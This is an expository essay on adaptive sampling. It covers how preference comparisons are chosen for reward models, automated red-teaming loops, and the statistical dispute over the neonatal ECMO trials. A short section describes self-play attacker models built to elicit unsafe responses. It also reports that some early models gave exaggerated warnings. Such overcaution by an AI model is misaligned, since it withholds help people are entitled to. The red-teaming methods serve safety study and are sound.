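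Double Thompson sampling adapts Thompson sampling to comparisons, which need two options at a time. It draws a plausible score for every answer and picks the answer with the highest score. It then redraws the scores until a different answer scores highest, and sends both answers to the judge.

Cercola and colleagues choose the first answer in the same way but offer two methods for choosing its rival. The "sparring" method picks the rival at random, favoring stronger answers. The other method picks the answer whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain, so the choice of rival adds no randomness. A setting between 0 and 1 mixes the two criteria. In one set of experiments, which used a mathematical test problem, an equal mix worked best.

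These duelling rules come from research on finding the best option while making few poor choices. That goal suits preference data less well, because a reward model must also identify bad answers, and a rule that keeps matching strong answers against each other provides few examples of bad ones.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing selection rules. It processes prompts in batches of 64, and 30 openly available language models from 12 families each answer every prompt. The largest model has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, so the answers vary widely in quality.

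A reward model then scores all 30 answers. It consists of many small networks on top of a fixed, shared language model. The average of their scores is the estimate, and the spread measures the uncertainty. During training, the small networks might all settle on the same solution, and the spread would then understate the uncertainty. The training method therefore holds each network near its own random starting point. This does not remove errors from the shared language model, which can skew all the scores in the same way.

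Next, the selection rule picks two of the 30 answers, and a judge decides which is better. The system retrains the small networks on both old and new comparisons before starting the next batch.

To see how much the rules differ, suppose there are only three answers, A, B and C, and the reward model puts A's score between 0 and 1, B's between 0.5 and 1.5, and C's between 2 and 3.

| Selection rule | What it looks for | Pair it sends to the judge |
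|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing in particular | Each pair a third of the time |
| InfoMax | The widest range of plausible win probabilities | Always A and B |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that might each be the best | C with A or B, half the time each |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and the rival it is least sure to beat | Always C and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A possible best and a possible worst | C with A 87.5% of the time, C with B 12.5% |
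| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | Always C and A |

Melikidze and colleagues designed the last two rules, which are new, to find pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. Models trained on the resulting data generally did better than those trained on data from the older duelling rules. With double Thompson sampling, the winning answers averaged 4.86 out of 5 and the losing ones 4.58, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 for the reversed version.

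This seems to contradict the argument for close calls. The two approaches' different aims partly explain the discrepancy. The information formula measures how much a comparison helps to estimate the scores precisely. In many of its tests, ActiveUltraFeedback instead trained a language model directly on the comparisons, where each pair is an example of what to write and what to avoid, and a sharp contrast makes a clearer example. This can't be the full explanation, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward models in the main test.

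InfoMax instead kept choosing answers from small, old models, because their erratic quality made their scores hard to predict. A better understanding of poor answers from obsolete models is of limited use. A rule that selects for uncertainty can use much of its budget on them unless somebody limits the pool of answers.

A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, judged all of these comparisons instead of people. It rated every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. This method agreed with the human preferences in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark 62.7% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues used it to make large experiments affordable and say that they do not aim to replace human judgement entirely.

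They also computed all the ratings before testing any rule, so choosing a pair only revealed an existing verdict. The same pair would get the same verdict every time, whereas two people might well disagree. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which contrasts help train a model when the judge is consistent, but weaker evidence about how well the rules would work with human judges who disagree or are careless. Simulated judges are common in this research. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, studies repeated rounds with a large reward model in place of people.

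### Searching for failures

In safety work, testers start with the current model and a list of behaviours to look for. When they find a failure, they look for more of the same kind. The developer adds the failures to the training data, usually paired with better responses, and retrains the model, which the testers then search again. This process produces training examples and a record of failures that depends heavily on where the testers looked.

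Nie and colleagues give a harmless example. Their chat model often answered Hindi messages in English. The developers collected examples from real conversations and found that the reward model favoured English answers, so they gathered extra comparisons to correct it. On a set of difficult test cases, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, though neither figure measures how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

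Other AI models now do much of the searching for prompts that elicit unsafe responses. In *ReSI* (2026), one model writes such prompts, the target model trains on safe responses to them, and the two steps alternate. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that it trained an automated red-teamer through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve against each other, and used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains three models together: one that attacks, one that responds and one that judges the responses. The judge learns from labels that several expert judges settle by majority vote.

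Such a loop can fail if the automated judge makes mistakes. If it labels an unsafe response safe, the failure never reaches the training data and the attacker isn't trained to pursue it. If it flags harmless responses, the target learns to refuse too much. The attacker's own training also affects which failures the loop finds. OpenAI says that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that involve images or audio, unfold over several turns, or seek content that its policies forbid. Finding few failures in those areas would be weaker evidence of safety than finding few in areas where GPT-Red had trained heavily.

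The instructions to human testers can also distort what the model learns. Bai and colleagues asked red-teaming crowdworkers to choose the *more harmful* of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. This helped them explore how badly the model could behave, but later turns contained few examples of thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. Some early models learned to give exaggerated warnings, such as urging users to seek professional help at the slightest sign of distress. Training on more ordinary requests for help partly fixed this.

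The red-teaming data were also collected much less adaptively than the helpfulness data. About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons involved the original language model, and none came from the weekly rounds. The data therefore recorded the weaknesses of a model that Anthropic had already replaced. In *Llama 2*, both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons. Such comparisons can train a reward model to prefer the less bad answer, but they provide no example of a safe one.

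### Which choices are random

A response-adaptive trial assigns treatments with known probabilities, so statisticians can use those probabilities to correct for uneven sampling. One method, inverse probability weighting, divides each observation by the probability of collecting it. Such corrections fail if the probabilities are unknown or if some items had no chance of selection.

Repeated rounds of data collection are partly random. A language model normally picks each word or fragment at random according to probabilities it computes, so a developer who keeps the exact version and settings can calculate how likely any answer was. But nobody knows the probability that a crowdworker would think of a particular prompt. Filters also affect which comparisons are included. Meta removes some pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so those pairs have no chance of inclusion.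 When Anthropic dropped comparisons with weak preferences, inclusion depended on the rater's judgment, so knowing how the researchers had sampled the answers would not be enough to correct for the filter.

InfoMax, DeltaUCB and the maximum-variance choice of a rival are deterministic selection rules. MaxMinLCB is also deterministic, except when it breaks ties. D-optimal methods usually pick a fixed batch, although a developer could instead use the design to set selection probabilities and draw from them. Both forms of double Thompson sampling and the sparring mode are random, and their selection probabilities can be recovered if the program saves the score ranges it used at each step.

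However, a method that chooses pairs at random can still give some pairs no chance of being compared. In the example with three answers, neither form of double Thompson sampling ever compares A with B. A developer could give every pair some chance, as trials do for every treatment, by reserving a small share of comparisons for pairs drawn with equal probability from all pairs.

Red teaming provides the least information about how prompts were chosen. Human testers follow hunches, so nobody can say how likely they were to try a given prompt. An automated attacker's probabilities can be calculated, but they change as it trains, and a developer who saves only the successful attacks has no record of the failed ones.

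Known allocations are feasible when the goal is to compare finished models. *RSI Arena* (2026) ranked language models by people's votes but did not settle the order of the leaders. Its organisers then ran a short extra round with three of the leaders, assigning half the contests to one pairing and a quarter to each of the others. They published those shares with the results of the 121 votes. Meta's live tests were not adaptive, and typically assigned 10% of users at random to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week.

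In Meta's side-by-side tests, a person chatted with two models at once and compared their answers. After each verdict, Meta randomly chose which model's answer would continue the conversation, regardless of which one the person preferred. If the preferred answer had always been used, the better model would have written more of the conversation and might have gained an advantage in later turns. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, continued from the answer they had chosen.

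### What developers disclose

Large AI developers tend to outline their loops but omit the details a statistician would need to reconstruct the sampling. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an attempt to reproduce repeated rounds with open tools, noted that the data, models and training details behind Claude and Llama 2 were not fully accessible to outside researchers.

Bai and colleagues were fairly open by comparison. They released their helpfulness data and reported the size of each part of the collection. They also warned that the group of crowdworkers changed during the project, which makes it harder to attribute improvements to the weekly updates. But they say only that they "often" deployed several models at once, and don't give each model's share of the conversations.

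Nie and colleagues disclose more about selection, including their quotas and their preference for prompts with low or variable scores. They give symbols but no values for two important quantities, the proportion of prompts kept after removing near-duplicates ($p$) and the minimum score for a training answer ($\tau$). Their procedure also picks the "most suitable" model to answer each prompt, but they don't define suitability.

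Academic projects can be more open. Melikidze and colleagues released their code and all the datasets they generated, so other researchers can rerun the selection rules and see which pairs each rule would have left out.

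## The ECMO trials in newborns and what so few patients could prove

People who argue about response-adaptive randomization still discuss twelve babies with failing lungs whom doctors at the University of Michigan treated between October 1982 and April 1984. Conventional care was a ventilator and drugs. The alternative was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, in which a machine draws blood from a vein, adds oxygen across a membrane and returns the blood to the body, so the lungs can rest for several days. Babies on ECMO need blood thinners, which doctors feared could cause bleeding in the brain.

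Before the trial, the Michigan group had tried ECMO on dying newborns, and 28 of the 40 who weighed more than two kilograms survived. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues designed the trial reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985) expecting 90% survival with ECMO and 10% without it. They did not want to give half the babies a treatment they expected to fail, so they used Wei and Durham's urn to assign treatments.

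### The urn, draw by draw

Each survival added a ball for the same treatment, and each death a ball for the other.

| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Lived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Lived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | ECMO | Lived |
| 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 1 | 83% to 90% | ECMO | All lived |
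| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Lived |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | No draw | Certain | ECMO | Both lived |

The doctors had decided in advance to stop drawing from the urn once ten balls of one kind had been added, and to use only the better treatment after that. They reached that point after the tenth baby.

The second baby's death made the odds three to one that the third baby would get ECMO. If the second baby had lived, the urn would have held two balls of each kind, and the odds would have been even. As long as babies on ECMO kept surviving, the chance that the next eight would all get it was 3/11, or 27%, however good conventional care might have been. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs and the same first two results, that chance would have been about 8%.

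The one baby on conventional care was also the sickest in the trial, as Ware (1989) noted in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. He was the oldest of the twelve when he entered and had the lowest pH and the most carbon dioxide in his blood, so he might have died on ECMO too.

Bartlett and colleagues designed the trial to pick a treatment. If survival differed by at least 40 percentage points, a trial of ten babies would have at least a 95% chance of picking the better one. If the treatments were equally good, the trial would still pick one, with a 50% chance for each. The Michigan paper nevertheless concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". In his *Rejoinder* (1989) to critics, Ware objected that hospitals using such trials to pick treatments would often adopt new ones that do not help.

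### Why the same data gave 0.051 and 0.62

The usual measure of such evidence is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatments did not differ. *Exact 2-Sample Permutation Tests Based on the Randomized Play-the-Winner Rule* (Wei, 1988) calculated one with a randomization test, which reran the urn's random assignments while keeping each baby's outcome fixed. The outcomes stay fixed because, if treatment made no difference, the second baby would have died and the other eleven would have lived whichever treatment they received.

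The real result favoured ECMO as strongly as possible, because all eleven survivors received it. Only two sets of assignments do that. The probability of the real one is

$$\frac12\times\frac13\times\left(\frac34\times\frac45\times\cdots\times\frac{12}{13}\right)=\frac{1}{26}$$

The other gives ECMO to all twelve babies. In that case the second baby's death adds a conventional ball, which makes later ECMO draws less likely:

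$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\left(\frac24\times\frac35\times\cdots\times\frac{11}{13}\right)=\frac{1}{78}$$

The two probabilities add up to 2/39, or about 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This calculation already allows for the possibility that the second baby was too sick to save, because it assumes he would have died on either treatment. The result is the probability that the urn would still have assigned every survivor to ECMO.

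Begg (1990), in *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials*, reported the p-value when the analysis also holds the 11-to-1 split fixed. Only reruns with exactly one baby on conventional care then count. That baby is the second with probability 66/1716, the first with probability 1/1716, and each of the last ten with probability 4/1716. These add up to 107/1716, so the p-value is 66/107, or about 0.62.

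Because of how the urn works, an 11-to-1 split is most likely to arise as it did, with the second baby the only one given conventional care. If he gets conventional care and dies, the urn gains an ECMO ball. If any other baby gets conventional care and lives, the urn gains a conventional ball, which makes a second conventional assignment more likely. No result with that split and those outcomes could favour ECMO more, so 0.62 is the smallest p-value this test could have produced and is not evidence that ECMO failed to help.

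In most trials, treating the group sizes as fixed does little harm, since a coin's split between heads and tails gives no information about the treatments. Under the urn, the split depends partly on the treatments' success. Proschan and Evans (2020), in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, oppose adaptive randomization but agree that treating the split as fixed discards evidence for ECMO. In this case it discards nearly all of it. The probability of the split was 6.2%, and the probability that the baby who died was the one on conventional care, given that split, was 62%. Their product is the 1/26 in Wei's calculation.

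Yet the split is weak evidence too, because the urn amplifies early luck. If all twelve babies would have lived on either treatment, every split from none on ECMO to all twelve would be equally likely, and at least eleven babies would get ECMO 15% of the time.

Begg gave five p-values in all, which differ in the assignment method they assume and in what they hold fixed.

| Assumed method of assignment | What stays fixed | p-value |
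|---|---|---|
| A fair coin for each baby | The order of survivals and deaths | 0.001 |
| The urn | The order of survivals and deaths | 0.051 |
| Every baby equally likely to be the one on conventional care | The number of deaths and the split | 0.083 |
| The urn | The number of deaths and the split, but not the order | 0.28 |
| The urn | The order of survivals and deaths, and the split | 0.62 |

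The 0.001 is wrong for this trial because the trial did not assign babies by a fair coin toss. The 0.083 comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables of counts. It is one in twelve, the chance that the baby on conventional care would be the one who died, and it also does not account for the urn.

Wei's figure is the most defensible of the five because its method most closely follows what the doctors did. But it treats all twelve assignments as random draws, although the last two babies received ECMO automatically. Applying the same method to only the first ten assignments gives 7/110, or about 0.064. Both figures also treat the number of babies as fixed, which the stopping rule did not guarantee.

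Connor's course slides, *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trial Design*, list twelve p-values that statisticians have published for these data, ranging from 0.00049 to 1, and a thirteenth entry marked "undefined". Connor advises settling how to calculate the p-value before the trial starts. That would have prevented much of this argument, but not the shortage of babies on conventional care. Statisticians still use both tests that hold the group sizes fixed and tests that do not, and *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials* (2024) covers both.

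### Setting the urn aside

Bayesian statisticians can avoid this dispute. They start with a prior and update it with the data, as Thompson's rule does. As Kass and Greenhouse (1989) point out in their *Comment* on Ware's paper, the update does not depend on the design. The urn's odds depended only on earlier results, which everyone can see, so they are the same whatever the true survival rates and cancel out. If $p_E$ and $p_C$ are the survival rates on ECMO and conventional care, what remains is

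$$L(p_E,p_C)=p_E^{11}(1-p_C)$$

With a uniform prior, the probability that ECMO is better comes to 98.9%. That sounds far more convincing than a p-value of 0.62.

But the baby on conventional care contributes little to the 98.9% probability. Without him, it is still 92%. The prior makes 10% survival on conventional care as plausible as 90%, and eleven survivals in a row suggest that ECMO's survival rate is higher than most of that range. Ware mentions a hospital where all 15 babies with a similar condition survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. If the prior counts those 15 as fully relevant, the 98.9% falls to about two-thirds. They may well have been less ill, but one death in Michigan is too little evidence to determine how much they should count.

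Bartlett and colleagues relied on their own experience, which suggested otherwise. Before ECMO arrived, more than 90% of the babies in their unit who met their criteria had died. After the trial, ten more babies met the criteria. All eight who received ECMO lived, and the two who did not receive it died. From 19 survivals in a row, the researchers calculated with 99% confidence that survival on ECMO was at least 78.5%, far above what they had seen with conventional care. In a comment on Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry considered this and other historical evidence ample. The argument is reasonable if conventional care was still saving as few babies as before, but the trial could not check that because only one baby in it received conventional care.

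### The Harvard trial

Ware and his medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals were not convinced by the Michigan trial, but they too expected ECMO to have a large benefit, because 11 of 13 comparable babies in their own records had died in 1982 and 1983. To limit deaths, they randomized babies in blocks of four, two to each treatment, until four had died on either one. After that, every baby would get the other treatment. The odds of getting each treatment therefore stayed even until the switch, whereas in Michigan they had shifted gradually.

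The trial began in February 1986. Of the first 19 babies, 10 got conventional care and 6 of them survived, while all 9 who got ECMO survived. Randomization ended after the fourth death on conventional care. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

Survival under conventional care had been much higher than the 20% Ware had assumed. Chance could explain the gap, but so could his choice of historical group, since he had searched the records for a group of babies with a high death rate. Relying on past patients has this weakness, and the Michigan argument had depended on them.

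For the randomized babies, a one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.054. Begg noted in a *Comment* (1989) that the more usual two-sided test gave 0.09. The two-sided p-value would have been 0.21 if one more baby had survived on conventional care, and 0.31 if one had died on ECMO. Ware found it ironic that an ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have been large enough to detect the effect he expected. The twentieth baby would have been due for ECMO anyway, and adding that baby as a survivor lowers Ware's one-sided p-value to 0.043.

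When ten babies had entered the second phase, Ware's team asked two physicians and two biostatisticians to review the trial. The reviewers advised the team to start randomizing again, but the team declined. Begg also thought that randomization had stopped too soon. He argued that more babies on ECMO could never make up for the lack of babies on conventional care. The survival rate on conventional care, 6 in 10, has a standard error (a measure of its likely error) of about 15 percentage points. The estimated difference between the treatments can't be more precise than that, even with a thousand babies on ECMO.

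Ware first reported, with 95% confidence, that ECMO raised survival by at least 13.1 percentage points. Lin and Wei (1989) found in their *Comment* that his approximation was unreliable for such a small trial. An exact method lowered the bound to 3.5 points, and Ware accepted the correction.

Despite his criticism, Begg wrote that he would choose ECMO for his own child, even if only 7 of 9 babies had survived on it. He objected that a trial also has to persuade doctors who did not run it. Kass and Greenhouse likewise thought a trial should bring people who disagree at the outset to a consensus. The Michigan trial did badly by that standard. *Pediatrics*, which had published the trial, soon carried two critical responses. One of them, Paneth and Wallenstein's *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule* (1985), remarked that most pediatricians were unlikely to know the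 trial's method.

### The UK trial

British doctors ran a much larger trial between 1993 and 1995, with 185 babies from 55 hospitals. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reported that 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, against 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. The risk of death was 45% lower with ECMO (95% confidence interval 23% to 61%, p = 0.0005). The organisers stopped the trial early on the advice of an independent committee because the advantage was already clear.

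| Randomized comparison | Survived on ECMO | Survived on conventional care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 | 100 points |
| Harvard, first phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 | 40 points |
| UK | 63 of 93 | 38 of 92 | 26 points |

The three figures are not strictly comparable, because the hospitals admitted different babies and the UK trial counted everyone assigned to ECMO, including the 16% who never received it. The Michigan doctors had picked the right treatment, but their data could not show how much better it was. Based on the UK figures, ECMO saves one extra baby for every three or four assigned to it. A hospital would need to know the size of that benefit when deciding whether to buy the machines and train the staff.

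### Twenty years of caution

Robertson and colleagues report that investigators rarely used response-adaptive randomization for about twenty years after the ECMO controversy, and that research on the methods also slowed. One exception was the 1994 fluoxetine trial by Tamura and colleagues, which kept the urn but added a burn-in to guard against another 11-to-1 split.

Lin and Wei had suggested something similar in 1989. They proposed randomizing eight patients in two balanced blocks, filling an urn according to the results, and drawing from it to assign the remaining patients. This guarantees at least four patients on each treatment, which is still very few, but the comparison group would no longer be a single unusually sick patient. Proschan and Evans approve of starting with a period of balanced randomization, called a burn-in, and suggest they would prefer to continue it for the entire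 trial.

The reaction went further than could be justified by one small trial in which each result sharply changed the urn's odds. Ten babies could have been enough to detect an effect as large as the doctors expected. If five babies had received each treatment, and all five had survived on ECMO but only one on conventional care, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.024. But four babies would then have died on conventional care instead of one.

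A simulation beforehand could have exposed the problem. Connor ran the Michigan urn 100,000 times with assumed survival rates of 75% on ECMO and 25% on conventional care. With ten babies, Fisher's test detected the difference only 12% of the time. Connor then tried a simpler criterion, which declares ECMO better if it has at least five more survivors than conventional care. With 18 babies, this criterion had 80% power, and its false positive rate was 3.5% when both survival rates were 25%.

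That protection disappears if both treatments work well. If every baby survives on either one, the urn makes all 19 splits equally likely, and seven of them give ECMO a lead of at least five, so the false positive rate is 37%. Connor asks whether guarding against this is worth the loss of power when the disease is so deadly. That depends on how sure the investigators are that conventional care does badly, and the Harvard results suggest they should not be too sure.

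### When one option has hardly been tried

A developer comparing two finished AI models can end up with the same kind of data. Suppose model A gives safe answers to 90% of test prompts and model B to 80%. An adaptive program that favours whichever model is ahead might run 1,000 tests on A and only 10 on B. The standard error of the estimated difference would then be about 13 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. Splitting the same 1,010 tests equally would have cut the standard error to about 2 points. More tests of A would not help, just as more babies on ECMO could not fix the Harvard comparison.

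The developer can fix this much more easily than the doctors could, by running A's prompts on model B as well. A minimum number of tests for each model is therefore easy to meet. It may be unnecessary if the developer only wants to choose a model for now and can easily switch later, because weak evidence can be enough for that. But the developer needs a fair number of tests on both models to convince outsiders that A is safer, or to say by how much.

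Having only one observation is somewhat less of a problem in preference data than it was in the Michigan trial, where only one baby received conventional care. A reward model also learns about an answer from comparisons of similar answers, so it has other evidence about an answer that people have judged only once. This doesn't help if the selection rule has avoided a whole kind of answer after poor early results. The reward model's low score for that kind of answer may then reflect one careless judge, and the rule will not collect the comparisons that could correct it.

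## Why adaptive sampling biases averages, and when it matters for a trained model

Averages from adaptive trials tend to come out too low because later patients correct more of the lucky early results than the unlucky ones. Suppose a treatment works in half of all patients. If the first few patients do well, the trial gives the treatment to many more, and their results pull the average back towards 50%. If the first few do badly, few others receive it and the average stays low.

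Robertson and colleagues distinguish the bias that adaptive sampling causes from the bias that time trends cause, because adaptive sampling causes bias even if nothing about the patients or treatments changes during the trial. This bias matters more when an AI developer publishes a failure rate than when it trains a reward model, as long as the reward model's assumptions are roughly right.

### How large the bias is

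In the smallest example, a treatment works half the time, and investigators give it to a second patient only if the first recovers.

| First patient | Second patient | Probability | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | None | 1/2 | 0% |
| Recovers | Fails | 1/4 | 50% |
| Recovers | Recovers | 1/4 | 100% |

Over many repetitions, the observed rate averages 0.375, although every patient had an even chance of recovery.

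Jack Bowden and Lorenzo Trippa derived a general formula in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $N$ the number of patients who receive the treatment and $\hat p$ the observed rate, so that the number of successes is $N\hat p$. Whatever earlier results led to a patient's assignment, that patient's chance of success is still $p$. The expected number of successes is therefore

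$$E[N\hat p] = p\,E[N]$$

The covariance of $N$ and $\hat p$, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is by definition $E[N\hat p]-E[N]E[\hat p]$. Substituting the first equation and rearranging gives

$$E[\hat p]-p=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,\hat p)}{E[N]}$$

In the example, the expected number of patients is 1.5 and the expected number of successes is 0.75. The expected observed success rate is 0.375, so the covariance between that rate and the number of patients is 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875. The bias is minus this covariance divided by the expected number of patients, or −0.1875 / 1.5 = −0.125.

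If the number of patients is fixed in advance, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. The average is too low when good results bring in more patients and too high when they end the trial, which is why trials that stop early for success exaggerate the benefit. Stopping early for failure makes the average too low. One common cancer design treats 13 patients and continues to a total of 34 only if at least four respond. For a drug that works in 30% of patients, the estimates from this design average about 27%.

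In simulations of the urn rule with 25 patients, Bowden and Trippa found that the bias was generally small. It was largest for the less effective treatment and grew with the gap between the two. The estimated difference between treatments is usually less biased than either average, because both averages are too low and the errors partly cancel. They cancel less if the trial protects the size of its control group. In a 140-patient brain cancer design, the number of control patients did not depend on how well they did, so their average was nearly unbiased. The averages for the new drugs were still too low, so the trial would slightly understate their benefit.

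### Reporting only the winner

The FDA draft warns that picking out the treatment that did best biases its observed success rate in the other direction, upward. Suppose two treatments each work half the time and each goes to two patients. Each treatment's observed success rate is 50% on average, but the higher of the two rates is 69% on average, even without adaptive sampling.

Now suppose each treatment gets its second patient only after a success. Each observed rate then averages 37.5%, but the higher of the two still averages 59%. A trial can therefore underestimate every treatment on average and still overestimate whichever one is reported as the winner. Selective reporting on public leaderboards inflates the scores of AI models in the same way. Retesting the winning model on fresh prompts removes this bias, but correcting each average for adaptive sampling does not.

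### Inverse probability weighting

If the trial assigns patients at random with known probabilities, statisticians can correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the second patient receives the treatment with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, and otherwise receives something else. The plain average now has a mean of 0.40. Inverse probability weighting divides each outcome by the probability with which the trial collected it:

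$$\hat p_{\text{weighted}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{I_i\,Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients in the whole trial, $I_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ received the treatment and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that patient $i$ was assigned to the treatment. After a first failure, only one trial in ten gives the treatment to the second patient. When that happens, the patient's outcome counts ten times, to make up for the nine trials in which the second patient did not get the treatment. With this weighting, the estimate averages exactly 0.50.

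But individual estimates can be absurd. If the first patient fails and the second receives the treatment anyway and recovers, the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, or a success rate of 500%. This happens 2.5% of the time. The estimate's variance is 0.69, more than five times the 0.125 from always treating both patients.

One fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Another, called Rao-Blackwellization, averages the weighted estimate over every order in which the same results could have arrived, giving more weight to orders that the assignment rule makes more likely. The last column of the table shows the average squared distance from the true rate, which reflects both bias and variance.

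| Method | Average estimate | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients, no adaptation | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Adaptive, plain average | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Adaptive, weighted | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Adaptive, weighted and divided by the sum of the weights | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Adaptive, averaged over possible orders | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The biased plain average has a lower mean squared error than both unbiased methods. Averaging over orders also gives estimates that an investigator would have trouble defending to a doctor. The estimate is 95% after one success in two patients, but 50% after a success with no second patient.

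A two-patient trial is an extreme case. With 25 patients and the urn rule, Bowden and Trippa found that dividing by the sum of the weights removed almost all the bias in four of six scenarios, with about the same mean squared error as the plain average. Dividing by the sum did worse in the brain cancer design, where the chance of receiving a poor drug could fall almost to zero after 60 patients. Averaging over orders worked best there but required a long simulation.

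Weighting cannot correct the bias when assignment is deterministic. In the first example, there was always a second patient after a success and never after a failure. Every observation therefore has a weight of 1, so the weights do not make up for the missing second patients and the estimate still averages 0.375. Weighting also fails for preference comparisons chosen by a deterministic rule such as InfoMax, unless the developer reserved some comparisons for random selection.

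### Margins of error

Removing the bias does not by itself give a valid margin of error. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows why, using two arms with identical outcomes. The experiment splits observations evenly in the first half, then gives 90% of the second half's observations to whichever arm is ahead. Each arm's plain average is too low by about a fifth of the standard error that an even split would give.

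Weighting removes this bias, but the estimate's precision then depends on chance. Each later observation from an arm has a weight of 1.1 if the arm is ahead at the halfway point and 10 if it is behind, and in the second case the second half adds nine times as much variance. Over many experiments, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one. The usual 95% interval is unreliable because it is based on a single bell curve.

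Hadad and colleagues therefore reduce the influence of low-probability observations. The simplest version of their method divides by the square root of the probability, which gives weights of 1.05 and 3.2 instead of 1.1 and 10. Each round then contributes the same variance whether the arm is ahead or behind. They also fill in the arm's running average for rounds in which the experiment sampled another arm. A little bias returns, but it disappears as the experiment grows.

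In simulated experiments with three arms, Thompson sampling and up to 100,000 observations, the usual intervals around plain averages missed the true value far too often when the arms were equally good or nearly so. The new intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the worst arm had only about 50 observations. The method requires that the probability of choosing each arm is known and does not fall towards zero too quickly.

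A confidence sequence is an alternative that also works with deterministic rules and remains valid no matter when the experimenter stops. Its intervals are often wide, and the experimenter must know some limit on the outcomes. A failure rate meets this requirement because each response either passes or fails.

*Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extended such intervals to experiments in which the assignment also depends on each person's traits. It allows the chance of trying each option to shrink but assumes it never reaches zero. Trial statisticians have worked on the bias from early stopping since at least 1986, when Whitehead published a correction for it. But *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, a 2022 review, notes that most research on adaptive trials had concerned false positives and power rather than estimation. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* stresses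 that a hospital needs a reliable estimate of a treatment's benefit to decide whether it is worth the risks and costs.

### Why a reward model can often ignore the selection rule

A developer who trains a reward model has no need for an unbiased average of anything. The reward model has to predict a verdict from a prompt and two answers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $a$ and $b$ for the answers, $y$ for the verdict and $\theta$ for the reward model's weights. The logarithm of the probability of the whole dataset, known as the log-likelihood, splits into two sums:

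$$\log L(\theta)=\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,a_i,b_i)+\sum_i\log \pi(x_i,a_i,b_i\mid \text{earlier data})$$

Ordinary training maximizes the first sum. The second sum comes from the selection rule and does not contain $\theta$. The weights that maximize the first sum therefore also maximize the total, so the developer can ignore how the program chose the comparisons. Zhao and Jun rely on this when they fit their reward model by ordinary maximum likelihood to comparisons that their own rule picked.

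This does not contradict the bias formula. The observed success rate in a trial is also a maximum-likelihood estimate, and it is too low on average in small trials. The likelihood argument implies only that the estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate, provided the arm keeps receiving patients. Reward models usually learn from many thousands of comparisons and share information between similar ones, so small-sample bias should rarely be their main problem. Calculating their uncertainty is harder. For example, the error bound that Zhao and Jun quote applies to comparisons chosen without looking at the verdicts.

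Bayesian estimates do not depend on the design at all, as with the Michigan ECMO data. In the first example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would estimate the success rate at 1/3 after a single failure, 1/2 after a success and a failure, and 3/4 after two successes. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, these estimates are exactly right on average. Among all treatments that failed in their first patient, for example, the mean true rate is 1/3, whether or not the investigators would have continued after a success.

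Bowden and Trippa hold the true rate fixed and average over imagined repetitions of the trial, while a Bayesian holds the results fixed and averages over the true rates that might have produced them. The quality of the Bayesian answer depends on its prior, and Hadad and colleagues note that purely Bayesian estimates can perform poorly over repeated experiments. A regulator who has to approve many drugs has more reason to care about repetitions than a developer who wants the best reward model from one dataset.

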